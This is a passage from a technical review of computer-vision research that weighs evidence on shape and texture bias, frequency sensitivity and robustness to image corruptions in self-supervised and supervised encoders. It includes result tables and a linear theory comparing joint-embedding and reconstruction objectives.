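$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

A correct first choice counts as 1 and a correct second choice as ½. Shape and texture have separate scores, so a model can do well on both. Shape preference is the shape score divided by the sum of the two scores.

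On these images, three self-supervised ResNet-50s, trained with DINO, MoCo v3 and SimCLR v2, had a significantly stronger shape preference than a supervised ResNet-50 trained with only random crops ($p = 0.009$). The difference was not significant on the cue-conflict test ($p = 0.684$). The supervised network's texture preference fell from 0.77 on cue-conflict images to 0.49 on these images, which is almost no preference. DINOv2 preferred shape on both tests.

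The new test also has problems. Its shape images show different objects, such as clocks and hourglasses, from its texture images, which show objects such as strawberries and brain coral, so a preference could partly reflect which objects a model recognizes best. Kim and colleagues also validated the test by checking that it gave the results they expected, including a shape preference for contrastive models, so it can't be entirely independent evidence for that preference. They expected it because contrastive training matches views with altered texture, such as blurred ones, so the preference would again be an effect of augmentation.

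### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the older conclusion about convolutional networks. They argue that the "texture" in cue-conflict images has an unfair advantage because it includes pieces of outline and often covers the background. They instead remove one cue from ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy remains. A smoothing filter that preserves edges reduces texture. Shuffling the tiles of a 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall shape, and shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The table gives the share of original accuracy that people and models kept on 800 photographs.

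| | Texture reduced | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ViT | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| DeiT | 93% | 94% | 73% |
| CLIP transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% |

The basic ResNet-50's performance drops far more when local shape is broken up than when texture is reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and aren't inherently biased toward texture. Better training removes much of this weakness without changing the architecture.

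But texture and shape aren't suppressed equally. By the paper's measurements, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture in an image, while shuffling the 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges between tiles. Even a network that used both cues equally would therefore be expected to lose more from shuffling. Comparisons down a column are safer because every model is tested on the same altered images, and they suggest that training strongly affects how much a model relies on local shape. The table contains no contrastive or masked encoder trained without labels or text, so it can't be used to test Park and colleagues' contrast between the two.

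### Recognizing objects from the arrangement of their parts

Another test keeps the local content the same and changes only its arrangement. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one object, such as a wolf, in one arrangement and a different object, such as an elephant, in another. A model scores a point only if it recognizes both objects. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1.2% of the time.

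DINOv2 and encoders trained on images and text scored near the top of the 86 models. DINOv2's ViT-B/14 scored 61.1%, compared with 23.6% for a supervised ViT-B/16 and 16.7% for a ResNet-50. BagNets, convolutional networks that combine evidence from small regions but ignore how those regions are arranged, scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so the edges where pieces meet are not enough to identify the answer.

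DINOv2's lead may not be due to training without labels alone. It also learned from far more images than ImageNet contains, and its ImageNet accuracy was 84.1%, against 76.4% for the supervised transformer. SigLIP is a closer match to the supervised transformer, with 75.0% on ImageNet, and it scored 77.8% on the anagrams, but it learns from text that accompanies the images. The SigLIP comparison does show that two transformers with similar ImageNet accuracy can differ greatly in how well they use the arrangement of parts.

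Doshi and colleagues also tested where this ability comes from. When they let each patch in one of DINOv2's middle layers attend only to neighbors at most one or two patches away, the anagram score dropped sharply. When they blocked those neighbors and left only distant patches, the score hardly changed. The supervised transformer depended less on distant patches. These results agree with the long attention distances that Park and colleagues measured in DINO and MoCo v3, and they link long-range attention to recognizing whole shapes.

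Shape bias and anagram scores are only moderately correlated (0.64). Training on stylized images raised shape bias substantially but barely affected the anagram score, so learning to ignore texture evidently doesn't teach a network to use overall shape.

### Masked encoders can find objects without texture cues

*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) presents the strongest challenge to the idea that masked encoders depend on texture. It tested 25 encoders, including DeiT III, AugReg and FlexiViT, which are transformers trained with labels. Linear probes were trained on photographs to decide whether each patch belonged to the main object or the background. The same probes were then applied, without retraining, to images whose object and background had been filled with random textures or plain colors. Another test replaced the objects with invented shapes surrounded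 by background.

| ViT-Base encoder | Photographs | Random textures | Invented shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 97.9% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| DINO | 97.5% | 93.9% | 95.1% |
| DINOv2 | 96.2% | 93.3% | 91.8% |
| DINOv3 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 96.3% |
| DeiT III | 97.9% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| AugReg | 97.2% | 89.8% | 86.5% |
| FlexiViT | 95.8% | 85.8% | 78.7% |
| Simple rule based on region size | 92.4% | 94.4% | 66.0% |

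MAE loses 2.0 points when the textures change and DINO loses 3.6, although both are the same size and learned from ImageNet without labels. If MAE's features mainly represented texture, its probe should have failed on this test. All three label-trained encoders lose more than DINO, although DeiT III is close at 3.9 points. Across all 25 encoders, masked and self-distilled models did not differ significantly.

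The random-texture results need some caution because a rule that uses only the size of each region reaches 94.4%, nearly as high as MAE. But that rule needs a perfect map of the regions, and it reaches only 66.0% on the invented shapes, where MAE and DINO both reach about 95%.

Finding an object is also a different task from naming it. An encoder could locate a cat by its outline and then identify it by its fur. The researchers chose the best layer of each encoder, usually one near the middle, while a standard classification probe uses features from the end of the network. MAE may therefore contain good shape information that such a probe doesn't use well, which would reconcile this result with Park and colleagues' findings for SimMIM.

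Predicting pixels doesn't seem to make a transformer represent texture in an unusual way either. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared DINOv2, CLIP and iGPT, a transformer that predicts an image's pixels one after another. It measured whether images that were close together in one model's features were also close in another's. The three transformers largely agreed about both simple and natural textures. VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on labels, agreed with them only weakly on artificial textures and more on natural ones.

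The transformers also predicted which kinds of texture 51 people found hard to tell apart, but VGG-19 did not. De Paolis and colleagues suggest that architecture matters more here than the training objective. The evidence for this is thin because the comparison includes only one convolutional network and six pairs of texture types, and the models also differ in training data.

### Which conclusions survive

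The difference in attention is the finding least weakened by the criticism. It doesn't depend on stylized images, it holds for several contrastive and masked methods, and blocking long-range attention in DINOv2 has the expected effect. The finding that high-frequency noise harms SimMIM more doesn't depend on stylized images either, but it comes from one pair of encoders trained with different augmentations.

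Some contrastive models rely on shape more than ordinary supervised networks do, but a supervised ResNet-50 with SimCLR's augmentations relies on it at least as much as SimCLR, so the general claim that contrastive models rely on shape is too broad. The claim that masked models rely on texture has the weakest support. It depends largely on stylized images, which have some of the same faults as cue-conflict images. MAE can also separate objects from backgrounds with random textures, which counts against the broadest form of the claim. "Sensitive to fine detail" describes the masked encoders more accurately than "texture-biased", because fine detail includes both the sharp edges that define a shape and the patterns on its surface.

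## Do shape and frequency biases predict which corruptions do harm?

The spatial frequencies an encoder relies on suggest which corruptions will harm it most. Noise and blur mainly damage fine detail (high frequencies), while fog and loss of contrast mainly damage coarse layout (low frequencies). An encoder should therefore make extra errors on noisy and blurred images if it depends on fine detail, and on foggy and washed-out images if it depends on coarse layout. These predictions match results well when researchers filter a network's input, but much less well for self-supervised encoders.

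### Corruptions as changes to a spectrum

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, subtracted each original image $X$ from its corrupted version $C(X)$ and computed the spectrum of the difference. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies. Gaussian noise adds about the same amount at every frequency, so it swamps the weak high frequencies first. Blur removes high frequencies, and fog and contrast loss change mostly low ones. To rank the corruptions, Yin and colleagues computed the share of the difference that passes a high-pass filter $H$:

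$$\frac{\lVert H(C(X) - X)\rVert^2}{\lVert C(X) - X\rVert^2}$$

They also measured how sensitive a network is to each frequency by adding a single wave of that frequency to the test images and recording the error. An ordinary network was sensitive to nearly all frequencies except the lowest. Training on noisy images made it much less sensitive to high frequencies and slightly more sensitive to the lowest.

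In its simplest form, then, the hypothesis is that the accuracy a network loses to a corruption grows with

$$\sum_f s(f)\, d_C(f)$$

where $d_C(f)$ is the energy that the corruption changes at frequency $f$ and $s(f)$ is the network's sensitivity there.

Shape bias gives a vaguer prediction, because the sharp edges that define a shape contain high frequencies. When Burgert and colleagues tested filters for removing texture, a Gaussian blur preserved about 35% of the texture in an image and only 66% of the shape. Blur should therefore harm a shape-biased network, but less than a texture-biased one.

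### The trade-off between noise and fog

The most direct test controls which frequencies a network can use. Yin and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on images passed through either a low-pass filter that kept about 4% of the frequency coefficients or a mild high-pass filter. They compared these with an ordinary network, a network trained on noisy images, and a network trained with AutoAugment minus its brightness and contrast changes. They applied the corruptions directly instead of using the compressed ImageNet-C files, so the accuracies aren't comparable with other ImageNet-C results.

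| Test images | Ordinary | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | Trained on noise | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 70.8% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 77.3% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 49.0% | 39.8% | 69.6% | 58.0% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 58.0% | 44.1% | 52.9% | 54.1% |
| Glass blur | 41.9% | 60.0% | 34.6% | 52.2% | 50.7% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 40.3% | 64.6% | 47.4% | 65.3% |
| Low contrast | 44.5% | 34.7% | 49.1% | 35.8% | 56.6% |
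| JPEG compression | 66.3% | 56.9% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 68.9% |

The filter results match the hypothesis almost exactly. The low-pass filter helped with noise and blur but lowered performance by 17 points on fog and 10 on low contrast, and the high-pass filter had the opposite effect on all of them. Training on noise led to a similar trade-off, raising performance by 25 points on Gaussian noise and lowering it by about 9 or 10 on fog and low contrast.

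Even for Gaussian noise, frequency bias explains only part of the difference between networks. The ordinary network lost 41% of its clean accuracy, the low-pass network 31% and the noise-trained network 6%. Most of the benefit of noise training must therefore come from something other than ignoring fine detail. Frequency bias doesn't explain the JPEG compression results either, since the low-pass filter made compression more harmful and noise training made it less harmful.

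Some training methods avoid the trade-off. AutoAugment improved accuracy on noise, fog and low contrast by 8 to 13 points each. The rotation task that Hendrycks and colleagues added to supervised training helped with noise and low contrast.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) adds a penalty to the training loss that controls which frequencies a ResNet-50 is sensitive to. On ImageNet-C, the network steered toward low frequencies was the most robust to blur. The network steered toward a broad range of frequencies gained the most on weather and digital corruptions, and the one steered toward high frequencies did better on those corruptions than on blur. The penalty changes sensitivity directly, so these results are better evidence that frequency matters than a correlation between different models would be.

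One of Yin and colleagues' experiments contradicts the simple formula. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average energy as fog at every frequency. The network became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, which should have helped it with fog, but its accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%, and it did worse on lighter fog too. Two corruptions with the same spectrum can evidently affect a network quite differently, perhaps because fog forms smooth, connected patterns and random noise doesn't.

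Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because they carry so much of a photograph's information, but that it can do without some high frequencies. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes robustness to fog, haze and low contrast as harder to obtain than robustness to noise. The hypothesis should therefore be more reliable for noise and blur than for fog.

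### Frequency and shape biases of self-supervised ResNets

Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, measured biases and robustness for 48 ResNet-50s. They ran all the tests on one system with the same image processing, which avoids copied baselines. They measured reliance on coarse layout by keeping only the lowest 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of each image's frequencies and averaging the share of clean accuracy that the network kept. The self-supervised networks in the table have frozen encoders and trained classifiers. ImageNet-C accuracy is the average over 19 corruption types.

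| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C accuracy | Shape bias | Accuracy kept on low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 76.2% | 41.1% | 21% | 63% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 39.6% | 18% | 44% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 41.5% | 18% | 43% |
| SimCLR v2 | 74.9% | 44.3% | 23% | 55% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 43.5% | 33% | 56% |
| Supervised, newer training recipe | 80.3% | 50.0% | 17% | 66% |
| Supervised, stylized images only | 60.2% | 39.8% | 81% | 56% |
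| Supervised, strong adversarial training | 54.5% | 28.8% | 72% | 78% |
| Supervised, DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8% | 59.5% | 52% | 84% |

By this measure, all four self-supervised ResNets depend more on fine detail than the ordinary supervised network does. Contrastive encoders are usually described as depending less on fine detail, largely because of comparisons between MoCo v3 and SimMIM in transformers. But SimCLR v2 and MoCo v3 are also two to three points more accurate on ImageNet-C than the supervised network, despite slightly lower clean accuracy. Neither shape bias nor frequency bias correctly predicts how the self-supervised encoders rank on corrupted images. MoCo v3 has a much stronger shape bias than SimCLR v2 but is slightly less accurate.

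A three-point lead is also small for this set of networks. A ResNet-50 with randomly weighted convolution filters scored 45.2% on ImageNet-C, higher than any of the four.

### Predictions and outcomes by corruption

The hypothesis is about how accuracy varies across corruptions, which the average hides. If contrastive ResNets depend heavily on fine detail, they should do worse than supervised networks under noise and blur and better under fog and low contrast. Tomasev and colleagues report accuracy for each corruption, so we can check this for SimCLR, BYOL, ReLIC and ReLICv2. The next table averages these accuracies separately over the three noise types, the four blur types, and fog and low contrast.

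| ResNet-50 | Noise | Blur | Fog and low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised (Hendrycks and Dietterich, converted) | 26% | 35% | 43% |
| Supervised (Lim and colleagues) | 34% | 34% | 49% |
| SimCLR | 24% | 19% | 50% |
| BYOL | 37% | 30% | 59% |
| ReLIC | 40% | 32% | 60% |
| ReLICv2 | 37% | 33% | 62% |

As predicted, all four self-supervised encoders do worse than both supervised networks on blur and better on fog and low contrast. The prediction for noise holds only for SimCLR.

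Both successes have simpler explanations, though. Removing high frequencies is a form of blurring, so Gavrikov and Keuper's low-frequency test is close to a blur test and should give similar results. Contrast changes in training probably explain the gains on low contrast, and they may also help with fog, which reduces contrast. The evidence also comes from different networks, because Gavrikov and Keuper didn't test BYOL or ReLIC.

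ReLICv2 does better than its predecessor on blur, fog and low contrast but worse on noise, possibly because its training sometimes removes image backgrounds. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) found that removing or swapping backgrounds during self-supervised training generally improved results on ImageNet-C but seemed to make encoders less robust to noise. The paper suggests that noise across the whole image makes it hard to tell the object from its background. An encoder that has learned to separate the two would then do worse on noisy images even if it didn't rely on fine texture to identify the object.

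Chhipa and colleagues list DINO's errors by corruption, but a second comparison adds to the doubts about their absolute figures. Their DINO network classified about 29% of images correctly across the 19 corruption types. Gavrikov and Keuper report 39.6% for a DINO ResNet-50 with the same clean accuracy (75.3%) and probably the same published weights. They warn that some researchers resize and crop the ImageNet-C files a second time, which loses detail. That could contribute to the gap, but it would hardly explain the 82% error on fog that Chhipa and colleagues report.

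Comparisons within Chhipa and colleagues' table are safer, and they don't support the hypothesis. DINO made more errors than SwAV under noise (78% against 75%) and under fog and low contrast (81% against 76%), although it made fewer on clean images. Gavrikov and Keuper measured nearly identical shape and frequency biases for the two methods, though the SwAV network they tested had higher clean accuracy.

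### Masked encoders

The results for masked encoders fit the hypothesis best when the corruption is noise. In experiments by Park and colleagues, high-frequency noise hurt SimMIM more than MoCo v3, and *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* reports that a fine-tuned MAE lost about half of its accuracy under noise.

The fine-tuned MAE that Shrivastava and colleagues tested coped better with defocus and motion blur than with noise. This fits less well with the idea that the encoder needs fine detail, because blur removes that detail. The test used few classes, but that is less likely to explain a difference between corruptions within one model. A network might cope well when a cue is missing but badly when it is wrong, and MAE's pretraining prepares the encoder only for missing information.

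Xie and colleagues' comparison of restoration tasks with MAE raises a similar difficulty. The inputs for super-resolution and deblurring lack much the same part of the spectrum, but ViT-Base encoders pretrained on the two tasks differed by 2.9 points of mCE.

Frequency bias also doesn't easily explain the effect of encoder size. Fine-tuned MAE overtakes supervised training only as the encoder grows, although the pixel loss stays the same. A frequency explanation would need evidence that larger encoders depend less on fine detail. Fine-tuning might cause this, since Park and colleagues found that it narrows the gap between SimMIM and MoCo v3, but larger encoders may also just learn more cues of every kind.

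### Does shape bias cause robustness?

Interest in shape bias as a remedy comes largely from the finding that training on stylized images increases both shape bias and robustness to corruption. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, separated the two effects by increasing shape bias without varying style. They converted photographs into edge maps, which are black-and-white outline drawings with almost no texture.

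The table compares ResNet-18s that were trained with labels on 20 ImageNet classes, using edge maps, stylized photographs or combinations of the two, and then fine-tuned with ordinary photographs included. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy should have little effect on the comparison. The table shows how many of 100 cue-conflict images each network classified by shape and how many by texture, along with its average accuracy over the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

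| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylized photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

Training with edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly lowered robustness. The most robust network gave only 22 shape answers, and the network with the most shape answers was 7 points less accurate on corrupted images. The robust networks were all trained on varied styles. Styles taken from other photographs in the dataset worked nearly as well as paintings, so the unusual look of a painting isn't essential either.

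Mummadi and colleagues conclude that stylization works as a strong augmentation and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. They found the same pattern in ResNet-50 and two other convolutional networks, and on a larger set of 200 classes. On the larger set, training on stylized photographs raised accuracy on corrupted images from 35.8% to 52.4%. Training first on edge maps increased shape bias further, but accuracy reached only 47.7%.

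These experiments show that increasing shape bias doesn't always improve robustness. Edge maps teach a network to use thin outlines, so other kinds of shape information, such as the arrangement of large parts, might still help. In a separate comparison, the edge-trained network did better than the ordinary one on speckle noise (67.8% against 61.3%) but worse on frost and pixelation, so its lower average doesn't mean it is worse on every corruption.

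Gavrikov and Keuper's tests of 48 networks support the same conclusion. Among the networks that were not adversarially trained, shape bias correlated with higher accuracy on drawings and other renditions but not with average robustness on ImageNet-C, ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ and the hard photographs of ImageNet-A. Reliance on low frequencies correlated moderately with robustness in this group.

Surprisingly, across all 48 networks, those better at using high frequencies also tended to have higher ImageNet-C accuracy. The network with the highest ImageNet-C accuracy, trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, kept the most accuracy on low frequencies. It was also among the best on images with only high frequencies, where it kept 9%, compared with 1% for the ordinary network. Robust networks may be able to use whichever cue survives, rather than preferring coarse layout. This would also explain why AutoAugment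 avoids the trade-off between noise and fog.

*Evolution of Low-Level and Texture Human-CLIP Alignment* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) provides weaker evidence for the opposite conclusion. The study tracked one CLIP ViT-B/16 from random weights to epoch 65. The model's texture bias and the share of CIFAR-100 accuracy it lost to Gaussian noise both peaked early and then declined, with a correlation of 0.618. The researchers suggest that a shift from texture to more abstract, shape-based features made the model more robust.

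Almost everything about a network changes during training, so two measures can fall together without either affecting the other. Sensitivity to noise was more closely related to how well the model's features matched people's ratings of image quality (0.836) than to texture bias. CLIP also learns from captions, and a single training run can't show whether an encoder trained only on images would develop the same way.

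### Features that a classifier barely uses

Another experiment by Mummadi and colleagues suggests why bias is such a poor guide. They kept the convolution filters of an ordinary ResNet-18 fixed and used corrupted images to retrain only the scale and shift parameters in its normalization layers. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 82.7% on speckle noise and from 43.0% to 77.3% on Gaussian blur. Retraining the same parameters on stylized images raised the number of shape answers from 63 to 130 out of 400.

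The network had therefore already learned filters that could support both shape-based and noise-resistant classification, but gave them little weight. A test of bias measures this weighting, which can change without new filters. A frozen self-supervised encoder that does poorly on noisy images may also have useful filters that get little weight. Mummadi and colleagues tuned the network on the same kinds of corruption they tested, so the gains show what the filters can support, but not how the network would handle kinds it wasn't tuned on.

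## Why might predicting pixels or predicting embeddings affect noise sensitivity?

Shape and frequency biases explain little of how self-supervised encoders behave on corrupted images. Another explanation is based on what the encoder has to predict. MAE's loss counts every hidden pixel, whether or not it helps identify the object. SimCLR, BYOL and DINO only have to make the embeddings (feature vectors) of two views agree, so they could in principle discard anything irrelevant. Researchers have proved parts of this intuition, but only for very simple networks. The proof that deals most directly with noise also assumes that the training images already contain the noise, whereas ImageNet-C corrupts only the test images.

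### What a pixel loss learns first

*Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) starts with an autoencoder with a linear encoder and decoder. If it can keep only $K$ features, it reconstructs the training images best by using the $K$ directions in pixel space along which they vary most. In photographs, these are mostly coarse patterns of light and dark, because most of a photograph's energy is at low frequencies.

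To test how useful these directions are for recognition, they trained a small ResNet with labels on filtered images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The network reached 45% accuracy with only the directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the directions that vary least, which account for only 20% of the variance. The result depends on where the cutoff is set, since Yin and colleagues' low-pass ResNet-50 stayed fairly accurate on clean images.

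Gradient descent also learns high-variance directions much faster than low-variance ones, which may be why MAE keeps improving over 1,600 epochs. The low-variance features that help with recognition have little effect on the reconstruction loss. On ten ImageNet classes, Balestriero and LeCun found autoencoders with the same reconstruction error whose features gave accuracies from 50% to almost 90%, though the more accurate ones had also been trained on labels.

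This argument explains why a linear probe does poorly on MAE's features, but applying it to noise would require a model of noisy images.

### A linear model of noisy images

Van Assel and colleagues provide one in *Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction*. Each training image is a signal plus Gaussian noise, $\tilde{x} = x + \gamma$ with $\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Gamma)$. The signal varies along $k$ directions and the noise along all the others. The noise is part of the stored image, so it is the same in every view and every epoch. Augmentation then adds random changes:

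$$\tau(\tilde{x}) = \tilde{x} + \theta + \alpha\gamma', \qquad \theta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Theta), \quad \gamma' \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Gamma)$$

Here $\theta$ is ordinary augmentation, $\gamma'$ is fresh noise of the same kind as the noise in the images, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the augmentation imitates that noise.

A reconstruction method trains a linear encoder $E$ and decoder $D$ to recover the stored image, including its noise:

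$$\min_{E,D}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_\tau\,\lVert \tilde{x}_i - DE\,\tau(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2$$

A joint-embedding method trains a linear encoder $W$ to give two views the same features:

$$\min_{W}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\,\lVert W\tau_1(\tilde{x}_i) - W\tau_2(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbb{E}_\tau\!\left[W\tau(\tilde{x}_i)\tau(\tilde{x}_i)^\top W^\top\right] = I_k$$

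The constraint prevents collapse, as negatives do in SimCLR. Let $C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \tilde{x}_i\tilde{x}_i^\top$ describe how the stored images vary, and let $\Sigma = \Theta + \alpha^2\Gamma$ be the covariance of the changes that augmentation adds. Both problems then have exact solutions:

$$E^\star = T P_k^\top (C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}, \qquad W^\star = U Q_k^\top (C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$$

$T$ can be any invertible matrix and $U$ any orthogonal one. The columns of $P_k$ are the top $k$ right singular vectors of $C(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$, and those of $Q_k$ are the top $k$ eigenvectors of $(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}C(C+\Sigma)^{-1/2}$.

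The important difference is which $k$ directions each method keeps. The model assumes that signal, noise and augmentation share the same axes, so each direction has a data variance $c$ and an augmentation variance $a$. Each method gives every direction a score and keeps the $k$ highest:

$$r = \frac{c}{\sqrt{c+a}} \ \text{(reconstruction)}, \qquad j = \frac{c}{c+a} \ \text{(joint embedding)}$$

The joint-embedding score is the share of a direction's variance that doesn't come from augmentation. It has no units, so a larger direction doesn't score higher. The reconstruction score does increase with size, since $r^2 = c \cdot j$. Leaving a strong but irrelevant pattern out of the decoder's output adds a lot of reconstruction error, so the encoder keeps the pattern.

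With unlimited data, each method recovers the signal directions only if the augmentation imitates the noise closely enough. For every noise direction, with noise variance $g$ and ordinary augmentation variance $t$, the conditions are

$$\alpha^2 > \frac{g}{\eta^2} - \frac{t}{g} - 1 \ \text{(reconstruction)}, \qquad \alpha^2 > \frac{1-\delta}{\delta} - \frac{t}{g} \ \text{(joint embedding)}$$

where $\eta$ and $\delta$ are the lowest values of $r$ and $j$ among the signal directions. As the noise gets stronger, the reconstruction requirement rises without limit, while the joint-embedding requirement levels off at $(1-\delta)/\delta$. Joint embedding needs less imitation if every noise direction has a variance above $\eta^2/\delta$, and reconstruction needs less if they are all below it.

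A linear classifier trained with labels has no such requirement. The noise is unrelated to the labels, so any apparent connection between them averages out with enough images. More images don't help the self-supervised methods in the same way, because the noise is part of how the images vary.

### One signal direction and one noise direction

Suppose the signal has variance 4, ordinary augmentation adds variance 1 to the signal but none to the noise, and the encoder can keep only one direction. The signal scores $4/\sqrt{5} = 1.79$ for reconstruction and $4/5 = 0.80$ for joint embedding. The encoder keeps the signal only if the noise scores lower.

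| Noise variance | $\alpha$ | Noise score, reconstruction | Reconstruction keeps | Noise score, joint embedding | Joint embedding keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | signal | 1.00 | noise |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.86 | signal | 0.74 | signal |
| 16 | 0 | 4.00 | noise | 1.00 | noise |
| 16 | 0.6 | 3.43 | noise | 0.74 | signal |
| 16 | 2.1 | 1.72 | signal | 0.18 | signal |

Joint embedding fails even on the weak noise if the augmentation doesn't imitate it. The noise is then identical in both views, so the model can match them by the noise alone, much as SimCLR can match views by their color histograms when it trains only on crops. Once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.5, joint embedding keeps the signal however strong the noise is. Reconstruction handles the weak noise without any imitation but needs $\alpha$ above 2 for the strong noise. With a single signal direction, the crossover point $\eta^2/\delta$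 equals the signal's variance, so here the advantage shifts from reconstruction to joint embedding at a noise variance of 4.

Balestriero and LeCun prove that adding equal Gaussian noise in every direction can't improve a linear autoencoder's features for any task. This is because the noise lowers all the scores above without changing their order, since $c/\sqrt{c+\sigma^2}$ still increases with $c$. Masking can change the order, and in their calculations it helped on CIFAR-100 but mostly hurt on a dataset of handwritten digits without backgrounds. Real networks don't follow the Gaussian result closely, since Xie and colleagues' denoising encoder did about as well as MAE on clean images.

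### The experiments corrupt the training images too

*Joint Embedding vs Reconstruction* tests the linear theory on handwritten digits, clothing images and gene-expression data with synthetic noise added, and the results match the theory's predictions. Its experiments with deep networks are more relevant to image corruption, but they don't measure quite the same thing as ImageNet-C.

Van Assel and colleagues gave each image a corruption that stayed the same in every epoch, then pretrained encoders on the resulting dataset. They evaluated linear probes on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy at the mildest and most severe corruption levels. DINO and MAE used a ViT-B/16, while BYOL used a ResNet-50.

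| Method | Pixelation | Gaussian noise | Zoom blur | Average relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 68.7% → 60.2% | 67.6% → 59.0% | 69.4% → 64.9% | 10.5% |
| BYOL | 66.7% → 58.7% | 67.2% → 56.4% | 70.1% → 63.8% | 12.4% |
| MAE | 64.9% → 46.8% | 61.6% → 44.8% | 64.1% → 51.3% | 25.1% |

MAE loses about twice as much as the joint-embedding methods, as the theory predicts for strong noise. But each method used its default augmentations, so the difference may not come from the prediction target alone.

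In their CIFAR-10 experiment, Van Assel and colleagues controlled for augmentation by training SimCLR and a supervised ResNet-50 with the same augmentations, excluding blur, for 1,000 epochs and with five random seeds. As the corruption grew more severe, SimCLR's accuracy fell much faster than the supervised network's. For corruptions such as fog and frost, SimCLR's accuracy could fall from about 80% to 40%, while the supervised network's stayed fairly stable.

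The training images were corrupted here too, so the experiment shows that SimCLR learns less than a supervised network from a foggy dataset, but not that a SimCLR encoder trained on clean photographs would be worse at recognizing foggy ones. The best evidence on clean training with matched augmentations is still the comparison by Geirhos and colleagues, in which the two kinds of network handled distortions about equally well.

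The theory may explain why foggy training images are such a problem for SimCLR. If each photograph always has the same fog, SimCLR can use the fog to match two views of one image. Adding fresh fog to each view should make this cue less useful, and doing so raised SimCLR's accuracy from 49.0% to 67.1% on fog of severity 4. VICReg, a joint-embedding method that keeps features varied and uncorrelated instead of using negatives, improved from 43.5% to 70.9% on the heaviest fog.

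Adding matching noise improved SimCLR in 67.5% of the 80 combinations of corruption and severity. The experiment tried two strengths of added noise, and if a gain at either strength counted as an improvement, chance alone would produce about 67%. The large gains on fog are better evidence that the noise helps.

### Where real corruptions break the assumptions

The most serious mismatch is that the linear model deals with noise in the training images, while robustness is measured with noise in the test images. If the training images are clean, the noise direction has no variance, so it scores zero under both methods and neither encoder keeps it. Both encoders would then be unaffected by that noise at test time, but real encoders plainly are affected.

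Real noise does harm because it also affects directions that carry signal. Sensor noise disturbs every direction, and blur removes part of the signal. Van Assel and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover corruptions intertwined with the image, such as spatter. Adding spatter to the augmentations didn't help SimCLR, perhaps because the spatter hid useful parts of the object.

If the noise overlaps with the signal, reconstruction may even do better in the linear model. Noise of variance 1 hardly matters along a direction with variance 100 but overwhelms one with variance 0.1, and reconstruction tends to keep the high-variance directions. The model therefore can't explain why MAE does worse than DINO on ImageNet-C after both have trained on clean photographs. A looser version of the argument might explain it, because ordinary photographs contain irrelevant detail, such as busy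 backgrounds, and an encoder that represents more of it has more features for a corruption to disturb. None of these experiments tests that idea.

The exact solutions hold for many kinds of augmentation, but the conditions on $\alpha$ assume additive noise that is independent of the image. Most corruptions don't fit that assumption. Lowering contrast scales down the differences between pixels, JPEG compression depends on the content of each block, and fog partly hides what is behind it. The conditions also assume a linear encoder, whereas a deep network can respond to combinations of pixels that no single direction captures.

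### Why masked training might keep attention local

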